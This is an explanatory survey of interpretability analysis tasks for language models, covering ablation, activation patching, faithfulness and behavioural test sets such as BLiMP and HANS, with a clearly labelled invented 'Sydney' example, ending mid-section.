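# Interpretability Analysis Tasks in Natural Language Processing: What Researchers Try to Explain in Language Models

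## What an analysis task is and how a language model is built

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Interpretability research tries to find out what such a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. This research is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers ask very different questions about a trained model, such as why it gave a wrong answer to a single prompt or what one of its neurons does. An analysis task consists of such a question, the kind of answer sought, and the test that the answer must pass.

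Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, note that interpretability has no agreed definition. They count as "interpretability and analysis" all work that aims at a deeper understanding of how natural language processing (NLP) systems behave or work internally. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, distinguish interpretability methods, which extract insights into some mechanism of the system, from explanations, which also communicate those insights to the people concerned in terms they understand. Their example is SHAP, a popular technique that scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Computing the scores is a method, and plotting them with guidance on how to read the plot makes an explanation. These definitions are broad enough that a regulator who only checks whether a model performs equally well for two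 groups of people is using an interpretability method, even though the check doesn't show what caused any single decision.

The word "mechanistic" is more ambiguous. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability": a causal account of the steps inside a network, any description of a network's internals, the work of one research community, and the whole field of interpretability. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the term for any work on a model's internals in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves it for causal explanations that evidence could refute.

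### From text to probabilities

Most of this research concerns the decoder-only transformer, which predicts each next piece of text from the text before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

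The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of Australia is" comes to about five. A table of learned vectors, the embedding matrix, supplies a list of numbers for each token. From then on every position in the text has its own vector, and the layers of the network change that vector only by adding to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block, and a vector *x* that enters the layer goes through two additions:

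*x*′ = *x* + attention output

*x*″ = *x*′ + feed-forward output

The result, *x*″, passes to the next layer. The vector at one position after a given layer is the model's representation of that token, and its numbers are activations. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each block, a step that most accounts leave out for simplicity.)

Attention moves information between positions. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, and these weights sum to one. The head multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. At "is", a head might put most of its weight on "Australia" and so bring information about the country to the position where the model predicts the next word. One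 pair of learned matrices determines where the weight goes and another determines what the head adds, so an analyst can study the two separately.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a non-linear function; the numbers that come out are the activations of the block's neurons. A second matrix turns them back into a vector. Ferrando and colleagues also write the block neuron by neuron:

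feed-forward output = *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …

Here *n*₁ is the activation of neuron 1 and *w*₁ is that neuron's fixed vector. A neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern in the representation, and the stronger the match, the more of its vector the neuron adds to the sum.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. If *z*(*a*) is the logit of token *a*, its probability is

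*p*(*a*) = exp *z*(*a*) / Σ exp *z*(*b*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program that runs the model draws the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

Since the final vector is a sum, the logit of any token is also a sum, with one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block. This holds exactly only if the analyst treats the scale of the last normalisation as fixed. Later terms depend on earlier ones because every block takes its input from the sum so far, so a change to an early component can alter what all the later ones add.

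### The Sydney example

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", giving it a probability of 0.55 and the correct answer, "Canberra", 0.30. The model and all its numbers are made up for illustration.

The logit difference, the raw score of one candidate token minus that of another, measures how strongly the model favours Sydney over Canberra. It follows directly from the two probabilities. Both have the same denominator in the softmax formula, which cancels when one divides them:

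*p*(Sydney) / *p*(Canberra) = exp( *z*(Sydney) − *z*(Canberra) )

*z*(Sydney) − *z*(Canberra) = ln(0.55 / 0.30) ≈ 0.61

A difference of zero would mean that the model considers both cities equally likely, and a negative difference would mean that it considers Canberra more likely. A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rai and colleagues point out that taking the difference also removes the effect of any component that promotes both cities equally, say by making any Australian city more likely.

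### Ablation and activation patching

To find which part of the network favours Sydney, researchers interfere with the computation and measure the change in the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. For example, researchers might replace the output of one attention head in a middle layer with its average output over many other prompts. Suppose this lowers the probability of Sydney to 0.44 and raises that of Canberra to 0.40. The logit difference then drops from 0.61 to ln(0.44 / 0.40), or about 0.10, so the head contributes much of the model's preference for Sydney on this prompt.

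Zeros are the simplest replacement, but they are arbitrary, and the later layers may never have received such a vector in training. The output may then change because the input to those layers is unusual rather than because the head's contribution is missing. An average is safer, but it can also be unlike any real activation. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is at the centre, where no real activation falls. Taking the replacement from a single real prompt avoids this problem.

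In activation patching, an analyst runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces a chosen activation with the saved one. For the Sydney case, the first prompt could be "The largest city of Australia is". Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.88 and Canberra 0.02, a logit difference of about 3.78. We save the output of our attention head at the final word, "is", and insert it at the same word in the run on the capital prompt. Sydney goes to 0.70 and Canberra to 0.14, so the logit difference is now ln(0.70 / 0.14), or about 1.61. The patch has raised the difference by 1.00 and closed just under a third of the gap between the two prompts. The head therefore seems to carry part of the information that distinguishes a question about the largest city from one about the capital.

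Ablation could not have shown this, since the head might have mattered because it carried the country, the language of the sentence or the fact that a place name should follow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment traces. If we had swapped "Australia" for "Canada" instead, the patch would have located the components that deal with the country. In both cases, the result applies only to prompts of the kind used.

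The direction of the patch also matters. What Heimersheim and Nanda call noising puts activations from an altered prompt into the original run, and those that break the behaviour are necessary for it. Denoising puts original activations into the altered run to show which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two methods can give different results. For example, if component C gives the right output only when A and B both feed it correctly, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still wrong. If either A or B is enough by itself, noising only one has no effect, while denoising only one restores the behaviour.

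Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. When an experimenter disables a head, another that was previously inactive may produce some of the same effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. In such a case, a head that adds 1.0 to a logit difference would appear to add only 0.3. A small effect from disabling a component is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

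Patching results also depend on the measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and found that the last token of the subject's name looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss components that push the model away from the correct answer.

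### Four choices that define a task

"Why does the model say Sydney?" is still too vague to have one answer. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, a critique of research on explainable AI (XAI), trace much of the field's confusion to questions like this. They borrow two terms from the philosophy of science. The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans is whatever we offer to explain it. An analysis task must specify both, along with a scope and a test.

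The explanandum is what an analysis tries to explain. It may be one prediction, a pattern of behaviour, the content of a representation or the role of a component. Freiesleben and König warn against confusing the model's prediction with the thing predicted. Patching can help explain why the network favours Sydney, but not why Canberra is the capital, which is a question about Australian history. Naming a rival answer narrows the explanandum further. "Why Sydney rather than Canberra?", unlike "why Sydney?", excludes the reasons any city name would fit the sentence.

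An analysis task also specifies the terms of the answer, which correspond to the explanans. The same preference for Sydney might be explained by the word "Australia" in the prompt, the concept of a largest city, training documents that mention Sydney alongside the word "capital", or the attention head that we ablated. All of these explanations could be correct at once, so two methods that appear to disagree about a prediction may differ only in the terms they use to explain it.

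Scope is local when the answer concerns a single input and global when it concerns many inputs or the whole model. The scope people need depends on their purpose. Calderon and Reichart contrast a physician, who wants to understand the prediction for one patient, with a scientist, who wants to understand a general phenomenon. The 0.51 that our head contributed is a local finding. To claim that the head generally pulls the model towards the largest city, we would have to test other countries where the capital is not the largest city, such as Canada and Turkey. Local results are often reported as though they were global.

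The last part of an analysis task is the test of success, which Freiesleben and König argue should follow from the purpose of the explanation. If a technique is meant to help with debugging, researchers should study whether developers who use it find and fix faults. The test also depends on whether the answer claims an association or a cause. Researchers can check whether the head is active whenever the model names a largest city by observing it across prompts, but they need an intervention to test whether the head causes the error. Causal claims are usually more desirable, as Freiesleben and König say, but they are harder to establish.

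### Faithfulness and plausibility

In any analysis task, an explanation can succeed by being plausible or by being faithful, and the two are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

An explanation can be plausible without accurately describing the network's computation, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a second program, trained on explanations written by people, writes a sentence of explanation for each answer. For our example it produces "Sydney is the best-known Australian city, so the model took it for the capital." This is highly plausible, but the program never had access to the network's computation and would write the same sentence if the error had a different cause. In contrast,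 a table of several thousand numbers listing what every neuron and head added to the logit difference of 0.61 can be an exact account of those direct contributions, but hardly anyone would find it convincing or even readable.

An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own performance improves, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

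Their argument implies that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness. People who rate an explanation report whether it fits their own idea of a good reason, and if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with words that annotators have marked as important has the same problem. For the Sydney prompt, annotators would mark the words that ought to lead to the right answer, but the model gave the wrong one. Freiesleben and König similarly distinguish a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why the difference matters with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of it, and takes that account for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may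 be the worst outcome in such a case.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no record of the model's "true reasoning" to compare an explanation with. Researchers rely on proxies, such as deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results vary across tasks and models. It treats validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, because every explanation simplifies and therefore loses something. They prefer a graded measure, which could show that a method is faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

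## The catalogue of tasks and how surveys have divided them

An analyst can define any number of analysis tasks by varying what is explained, the terms and scope of the explanation, and how it is tested. The eight in the table cover most of the research on language models. This division combines distinctions from several published surveys, none of which lists all eight as separate tasks.

| Task | Question | Form of answer | Access needed | Usual test |
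|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour across inputs | What does the model do on inputs of a certain kind? | Scores on sets of inputs, often pairs that differ only in the property under study | Inputs and outputs | The pattern recurs on new inputs |
| Explaining a prediction by its input | Which parts of the input led to this output? | A score for each word, or an edited input that changes the output | Inputs and outputs; weights for some methods | The output changes when the analyst removes or replaces the high-scoring words |
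| Explaining a prediction in the model's words | What reasons does the model give for this output? | A passage of text | Inputs and outputs | The output changes when the stated reason no longer applies |
| Tracing behaviour to training | Which documents or stages of training produced this behaviour? | A ranking of training documents, or a record of when the behaviour appeared | Training data or copies of the model saved during training; usually weights | Retraining without the documents weakens the behaviour |
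| Finding what a representation holds | Does this vector encode a given property? | The accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the vector | Activations | The probe does better than a control, such as a probe for random labels |
| Describing a component | What does this neuron, attention head or feature do? | A short description | Activations, and a way to alter them | The description predicts when the component is active and what happens when the analyst alters it |
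| Finding a mechanism | By what steps does the model produce this behaviour? | A circuit: a set of components and connections, with a role for each | Weights and activations | The circuit reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network |
| Diagnosing errors | Why does the model fail on these inputs? | Types of error, each with a cause | Depends on the suspected cause | A repair aimed at the cause removes the errors |

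In the sixth row, a feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, often as a direction that involves many neurons. Scope has no row of its own because it can vary within a task. For example, a researcher can look for the mechanism behind one prediction or behind many.

For the invented model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the eight tasks become eight questions, in the order of the table:

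1. Does the model also name the largest city instead of the capital for Canada, Turkey and similar countries?
2. Which words of the prompt raise the score of Sydney relative to Canberra?
3. What reason does the model give when a user asks why it answered "Sydney"?
4. Which training documents made Sydney more likely, and when in training did the preference appear?
5. Does the vector at "is" encode the fact that Canberra is the capital, even though the model answers otherwise?
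6. What does the attention head that added 0.51 to the logit difference do on other prompts?
7. Through which heads, feed-forward blocks and connections does the model get from "capital" and "Australia" to "Sydney"?
8. Does the model lack the right fact, or does it hold the fact and fail to use it?

Answering one question usually leaves the others open. If a probe finds Canberra in the vector at "is", we still don't know which component outweighs it, or which training documents made the model favor Sydney. Diagnosing errors is the least independent task because it uses the methods of all the others. It has its own row because it is judged differently, by whether a developer can use the diagnosis to predict which repair will work.

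### How surveys divide the field

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2019) appeared when much of the research concerned recurrent networks and machine translation. Older language systems used properties that people understood, such as parts of speech, and researchers wanted to know whether neural networks had learned them from raw text. The survey therefore begins with the linguistic information that networks capture. Its other main themes are visualisation, challenge sets (test inputs built around particular phenomena), adversarial examples and explaining predictions.

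These headings mix questions with techniques. Probing and clustering activations both help show what a representation holds, but Belinkov and Glass put probing under linguistic information and clustering under visualisation. Visualisation also includes scores that attribute a prediction to words in the input. Belinkov and Glass call explaining predictions relatively underexplored, but part of that gap may reflect how they classified these scores.

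*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by whether they explain a prediction through the training data, the test input or both. In our example, the training data would be the documents that associated Sydney with Australia, and the test input would be the words of the prompt. This division gives training data more prominence than most other surveys do. However, questions about what a neuron does across many inputs don't fit naturally into it, because they don't start from a prediction.

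Calderon and Reichart sort methods by the "mechanism" explained, which for them is any process that connects two states of the system. The process between raw text and tokens, for instance, is the tokenizer. They distinguish four types:

- Input-output methods relate the text to the prediction, for example the word "Australia" to the answer "Sydney".
- Concept-output methods replace the raw text with something more abstract, such as whether the question concerns a capital, however the user phrases it.
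- Input-internal methods relate the text to a representation, for example by probing the vector at "is".
- Internal-internal methods deal with the function of components such as attention heads.

They also group methods into seven paradigms: attribution to the input, probing (with clustering), mechanistic interpretability, diagnostic sets, counterfactuals, natural language explanations and self-explaining models. A self-explaining model has some of the explanation built into its design. In a concept bottleneck model, for instance, a network predicts human-readable concepts, and a simple formula computes the output from them. The catalogue has no row for such models because it lists questions about existing systems, and self-explaining models are a way of building new ones.

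This scheme leaves out training documents because both ends of a "mechanism" are states of the running system. It also groups test sets, word scores and written explanations under input-output, though they need quite different tests. Calderon and Reichart classify written explanations as intrinsic, meaning the model produces them during the prediction and relies on them. But the class includes explanations that a model writes after its answer, and these cannot have influenced it.

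The survey by Rai and colleagues is closest to the catalogue because it is also organised by task, though it covers only work on a model's internals. In a targeted feature study, researchers choose a property in advance and check whether a representation encodes it. In an open-ended feature study, they try to list everything the representation encodes, including properties they did not anticipate. A circuit study explains either a behaviour or a single component, and a universality study checks whether the same features and circuits recur in other models or tasks. The catalogue treats universality as a question of scope rather than a separate task, since researchers can repeat any of its eight tasks on another model. It separates components from mechanisms because, as Rai and colleagues note, a general account of one component has to hold across many tasks, while a circuit need only explain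 one behaviour.

Errors fit poorly into their scheme. They advise researchers to study behaviours the model performs accurately, because poor performance suggests that the mechanism may be ill-defined or absent. By that standard, the Sydney answer is a bad target if it is an isolated slip. But if the model consistently names a country's largest city, researchers have a stable behaviour to explain, even though the answers are wrong.

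Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, arrange over 200 papers along an engineering pipeline that finds the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, then changes it to make the model safer, more capable or more efficient. This order makes the research's practical purpose clear, but "locating" covers methods that support very different conclusions. A probe shows that information is present in a layer, patching shows that the layer affects the output, and a circuit shows how several parts work together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard way to evaluate localisation and that applied studies often rely on a single method. Even a successful repair is weak evidence that the researchers found the right place, unless the same change works less well elsewhere in the network.

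### Borderline cases

Surveys disagree most about how to classify techniques that can help answer several questions. An attention map, for example, shows how much weight a head gives to each position in the text. Belinkov and Glass treat it as a visualisation and Calderon and Reichart as attribution to the input, while Rai and colleagues use it mainly to form hypotheses about what a head does. This catalogue classifies it by the claim the researcher makes. Suppose that, at the word "is", a head puts 0.8 of its weight on "Australia". A researcher who claims that the word caused the answer is explaining a prediction by its input, which can be tested by changing the word. Claiming that the head fetches information about countries is describing a component, and testing that requires many other prompts and an intervention on the head. The attention map alone is not enough to establish either claim.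 By the middle layers, the vector at "Australia" also contains information from earlier words, so weight on that position can't be read as weight on the word alone.

Adversarial examples are inputs with a small change, such as a typo, that people hardly notice but that alters the model's output. Belinkov and Glass treat them as a separate theme, and Calderon and Reichart count them as a kind of counterfactual. If misspelling "capital" changes a model's answer from "Sydney" to "Melbourne", that single case helps to explain a prediction by its input. Measuring how often the answer changes across a thousand such misspellings tests the model's behaviour across inputs. Calderon and Reichart observe that NLP researchers mostly use the altered texts as extra training data or to search for ways to break a model's safeguards. Such work may not involve an analysis task.

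Steering changes a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction, often by adding a vector. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers use the same ablation and patching operations to find causes and to control behaviour. Rai and colleagues mention steering as a test of whether a feature has the effect its description implies. For example, if researchers think they have found a direction for "largest city", they might add it while the model processes "The capital of Canada is". If the answer moves from Ottawa to Toronto, the result supports their description. It doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction, and a large enough vector may simply disrupt the later layers. A developer who adds the vector only to change the answers is using steering as an application, without explaining the model.

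A reader can place any of the three techniques in the catalogue only once the researcher has stated a claim. The technique alone isn't enough to identify a paper's task, which limits any attempt to count the tasks from titles and abstracts.

### How often researchers do each kind of work

Calderon and Reichart attempted such a count for the years 2015 to 2024. They searched the academic database Semantic Scholar for phrases such as "LLM interpretability" and retrieved 14,676 papers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, classified 2,009 of them as relevant based on their titles and abstracts. It also assigned each paper one paradigm, by majority vote over three attempts. The NLP category includes the rest of computer science, and the other papers come from fields such as medicine, psychology, neuroscience and economics.

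| Label in the study | Closest task in the catalogue | NLP (1,495 papers) | Other fields (514 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the input | Explaining a prediction by its input | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| LIME and SHAP | Explaining a prediction by its input | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Natural language explanations | Explaining a prediction in the model's words | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Probing | Finding what a representation holds | 11.2% | 6.2% |
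| Clustering | Finding what a representation holds | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Describing a component; finding a mechanism | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial attacks | Depends on the claim | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Diagnostic sets | Testing behaviour across inputs | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Counterfactuals | Explaining a prediction by its input; testing behaviour across inputs | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Self-explaining and classic models | None | 7.2% | 7.4% |
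| Unknown | – | 4.3% | 7.4% |

LIME and SHAP get their scores by fitting a simple model around a single prediction. Attribution methods, including these two, account for about 37% of the papers in NLP and 48% of those outside it. Mechanistic interpretability accounts for only nine papers outside NLP in ten years.

Within NLP, attribution fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to 30% in 2024, while natural language explanations rose from about 10% to 25%. Large language models seem to account for much of the recent change. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 outside NLP, 48.7% of those that used a large language model relied on natural language explanations, compared with 6.2% of those that did not.

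The count omits some tasks and probably underestimates others. It has no label for tracing behaviour to training or for diagnosing errors, so any papers on these were given another label or marked "unknown". Diagnostic sets make up only 3.6% of the NLP count, but the search kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "interpretability", "explanation" or "understanding", so it could easily have missed test sets presented simply as benchmarks. The data also end in mid-2024.

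To check the labels, one of the two researchers classified 100 papers by hand, agreeing with the language model on the paradigm in 92% of cases but on scope (whether the explanation was local or global) in only 81%. Agreement on scope rises to 92% if disagreements involving the label "unknown" are excluded. Calderon and Reichart also filled in many unknown scopes by rule, for example marking attribution as local and probing as global. Their finding that 57% of NLP papers give local explanations therefore partly reflects how common each paradigm is, and it looks less reliable than the paradigm shares themselves.

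The language model labelled 5.2% of the NLP papers and 1.9% of the others as causal. It applied this label when the abstract mentioned a causal method, so the true share may be higher. Most of the tests in the catalogue require changing an input, an activation or the training data, but few abstracts mention that kind of evidence.

The number of papers on a task is a poor measure of their influence, which Mosbach and colleagues studied with a citation graph and a survey. They collected all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, then added the works these papers cite and the works that cite them, for 185,384 in total. Interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. Among conference papers whose subject area was known, only 37% of citations to interpretability work came from other interpretability papers, so researchers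 in other areas do read it.

The survey had 138 respondents, 61% of whom worked on topics other than interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues examined the 29 papers that more than one respondent named as an influence. About a third of these analyse representations, and 24% involve probing. Attention analysis appears in 21%, and attribution, interventions and mechanistic interpretability in 17% each. Attribution thus looks less prominent, and probing more prominent, than in Calderon and Reichart's count. However, 17% of 29 papers is only five, and one paper can have several themes. Among the 50 most cited interpretability papers, by contrast, 40% are general analyses, 32% deal with evaluation and 16% involve probing.

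Mosbach and colleagues also looked at 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed new methods. Papers on reducing bias, for example, cite test sets that measure stereotypes, so behavioural tests can lead to changes in models without any explanation of how the models work internally. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability did not draw heavily on any interpretability work.

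Most respondents agreed that progress in NLP would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. While 72% called it very important for work on bias, 31% considered it unimportant for engineering large models. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. The sample was self-selected, and 41% were doctoral students, so these figures reflect academic opinion better than industrial practice, where the usefulness of interpretability is also disputed.

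### Choosing a task

Researchers should choose a task based on the decision that depends on the answer. Suppose a publisher wants to use our model in a geography app. Before releasing the app, the publisher needs to know how often the model confuses capitals with largest cities, and so needs to test its behaviour across many countries. An explanation of the Sydney answer alone, however accurate, would not help. If the error rate is too high, the developers need a diagnosis and may then look for the component or the training documents responsible.

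Other audiences need different kinds of explanation. A student who received the wrong capital wants an explanation of that one answer. Word scores are manageable for a five-word prompt, but Calderon and Reichart warn that they overwhelm readers of longer texts, for whom a few concepts may work better. Calderon and Reichart expect regulators to prefer methods that work on any model, such as a fixed test set, because regulators can apply the same standard to every company. For scientists, an association is sometimes enough. One group that Calderon and Reichart cite interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and found that boredom might be a risk factor for suicidal thoughts, a hypothesis that other researchers could test in a controlled study.

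Convenience also influences which methods researchers choose. Calderon and Reichart attribute the popularity of SHAP and LIME outside NLP largely to familiar, well-documented software, and the popularity of written explanations to the ease of prompting. They worry about the rapid adoption of written explanations because it is still unclear how faithful these are. Researchers generally neglect model internals, but 64% of neuroscience papers use probing because researchers in that field want to compare a model's representations with brain activity.

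The analyst's access to the model then limits the choice of task. Through a service that returns only text, an analyst can test behaviour, replace words in the prompt and ask the model for its reasons. If the service also returns probabilities, the same experiments can detect smaller effects. For instance, replacing a word might lower the logit difference between Sydney and Canberra from 0.61 to 0.20 without changing the most likely answer. Studying representations, components and mechanisms requires access to read the model's activations and, for most tests, to change them. Tracing an answer to particular documents also requires the training data, which a company may withhold even when it publishes the weights.

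An analyst without access to a model's internals can study a similar open model instead, but the findings may not carry over. Rai and colleagues report that only 1–5% of neurons were universal across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random training seed.

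## Testing what a model responds to across many inputs

In a behavioural test, researchers form a hypothesis about how a model responds to a certain kind of input, then check it by running the model on many such inputs. Because they need only the outputs, they can use the same test on an open model, a commercial service or a program with hand-written rules.

### Building a test

For the invented model that answers "Sydney", one hypothesis is that it tends to name the largest city when a prompt asks for the capital. To isolate this tendency, an analyst could use the same prompt, "The capital of … is", for 100 places whose capital is their largest city and 100 places whose capital is not. (There aren't 100 countries of the second kind, so the list has to include states and provinces.)

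The analyst then writes down a prediction before looking at any output. In this example, the analyst predicts that the model will be less accurate on the second group, and that most of its wrong answers there will be the largest city. Without a fixed prediction, anyone who reads enough answers will find some group of places where the model happens to do badly. Searching for such groups is useful for diagnosing errors, but any pattern found this way needs to be tested on new inputs.

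Suppose the model gets 97 of 100 capitals right in the first group and 70 of 100 in the second. The gap is 27 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 37, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If 26 of the 30 errors in the second group name the largest city, the second half of the prediction holds too. The score of 70 also rules out the extreme version of the hypothesis, that the model always names the largest city, because such a model would score 0 in the second group. The score of 97 is weaker evidence that the model knows the capitals than it looks, because naming the largest city would give the right answer for every place in the first group.

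Word frequency could still explain the errors. Large cities appear in text more often than small ones, and the model may simply produce whichever city appeared most often alongside the country's name in its training text. To test this, the analyst can count mentions in a large body of text and split the second group by how often each capital appears. Suppose 40 of the capitals appear at least as often as the largest city, and 60 appear less often. If the model gets 38 of the 40 right but only 32 of the 60, frequency is the better explanation, because city size hardly matters once a capital is well known. If it gets 28 of the 40 and 42 of the 60, accuracy is 70% in both groups, and frequency doesn't account for the errors.

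Using made-up places removes the problem of how often names appear in training. A prompt could state that Tarn is the largest city of Veloria and Oss its capital, and then ask for the capital. Neither city's name appears in the training data, but the test now measures how the model uses information in the prompt rather than what it recalls from training.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

A minimal pair controls for such rival causes by comparing two inputs that differ only in the property under study. "The cats annoy Tim" is acceptable English and "The cats annoys Tim" is not, but the two sentences match in topic, length and nearly every word. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote templates for the sentences, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items.

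A language model passes on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For a sentence of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the log probability is a sum over positions:

log *p*(sentence) = Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁)

Language models assign lower probability to sentences that are longer or contain rarer words, whether or not they are grammatical. A single sentence's probability is therefore a poor measure of its grammaticality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theoretical analysis and 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unpaired. Within pairs, where both sentences have almost the same meaning, differences in probability correlated with human judgments.

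*QFrBLiMP* (2025), a French benchmark of this kind, leaves out private models because scoring requires access to their probabilities.

In the original tests, guessing would have scored 50%, and a model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2%. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual human raters, but its accuracy varied widely depending on the grammatical rule being tested. It scored 99.6% on pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", slightly higher than people did. On pairs testing restrictions on how questions are formed, such as the one that rules out "Which is John fixing bikes?", it scored 70.6%, compared with 84.9% for people.

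A high score on one set of test sentences can exaggerate what a model has learned. When Warstadt and colleagues placed a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", GPT-2's accuracy on agreement fell by 22 points. The models also detected when a sentence lacked a gap that a question word requires, but not when it contained a gap where none was allowed. A model that had learned the general rule would have detected both errors. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept from a single set.

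Templates make this problem worse because they produce many sentences with the same structure. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for low structural diversity and implausible sentences. Warstadt and colleagues had already addressed plausibility, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability should still come from the grammar. Their argument doesn't address the low diversity, which matters because a thousand pairs from one template may amount to little more than one test.

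*BLiMP-RO* (2026) surveys later benchmarks for other languages, which often take their sentences from other sources. Some alter sentences from existing corpora, which are more varied but harder to control. BLiMP-RO has only about ten hand-written Romanian pairs per construction, but 50 to 56 native speakers judged each item. For the original BLiMP, 20 people judged just five pairs from each set, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of them.

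*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that three commercial models, when used in place of people to check minimal pairs, missed most of the pairs people rejected. The pairs they did flag tended to be ones that other language models get wrong, so removing them raises scores without making the test more valid. The evidence comes from three datasets and from open models of at most 9 billion parameters.

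Recent models do very well on simple agreement but less well on some other contrasts. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context, which is why "The truck has ever tipped over" is not acceptable. On 1,771 Dutch pairs, six open models averaged 87.9%, compared with 96.3% on Dutch agreement pairs from an earlier benchmark. The largest model, Llama 70B, scored 94.9%, so much of the gap comes from weaker models.

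### HANS and success for the wrong reason

Minimal pairs are one kind of challenge set, a collection of inputs built to test a particular ability or weakness. Another kind contains inputs on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced one such set, HANS, for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another.

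Their hypothesis was that models say yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. They tested three versions of this shortcut:

- Lexical overlap: all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
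- Constituent: the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 cases that support the overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, which was good reason to suspect that models trained on it learn the shortcut. HANS has 30,000 pairs from 30 templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer for half of them. A model that follows the shortcuts should therefore score near 100% on that half and near 0% on the other, while guessing would give about 50% on both.

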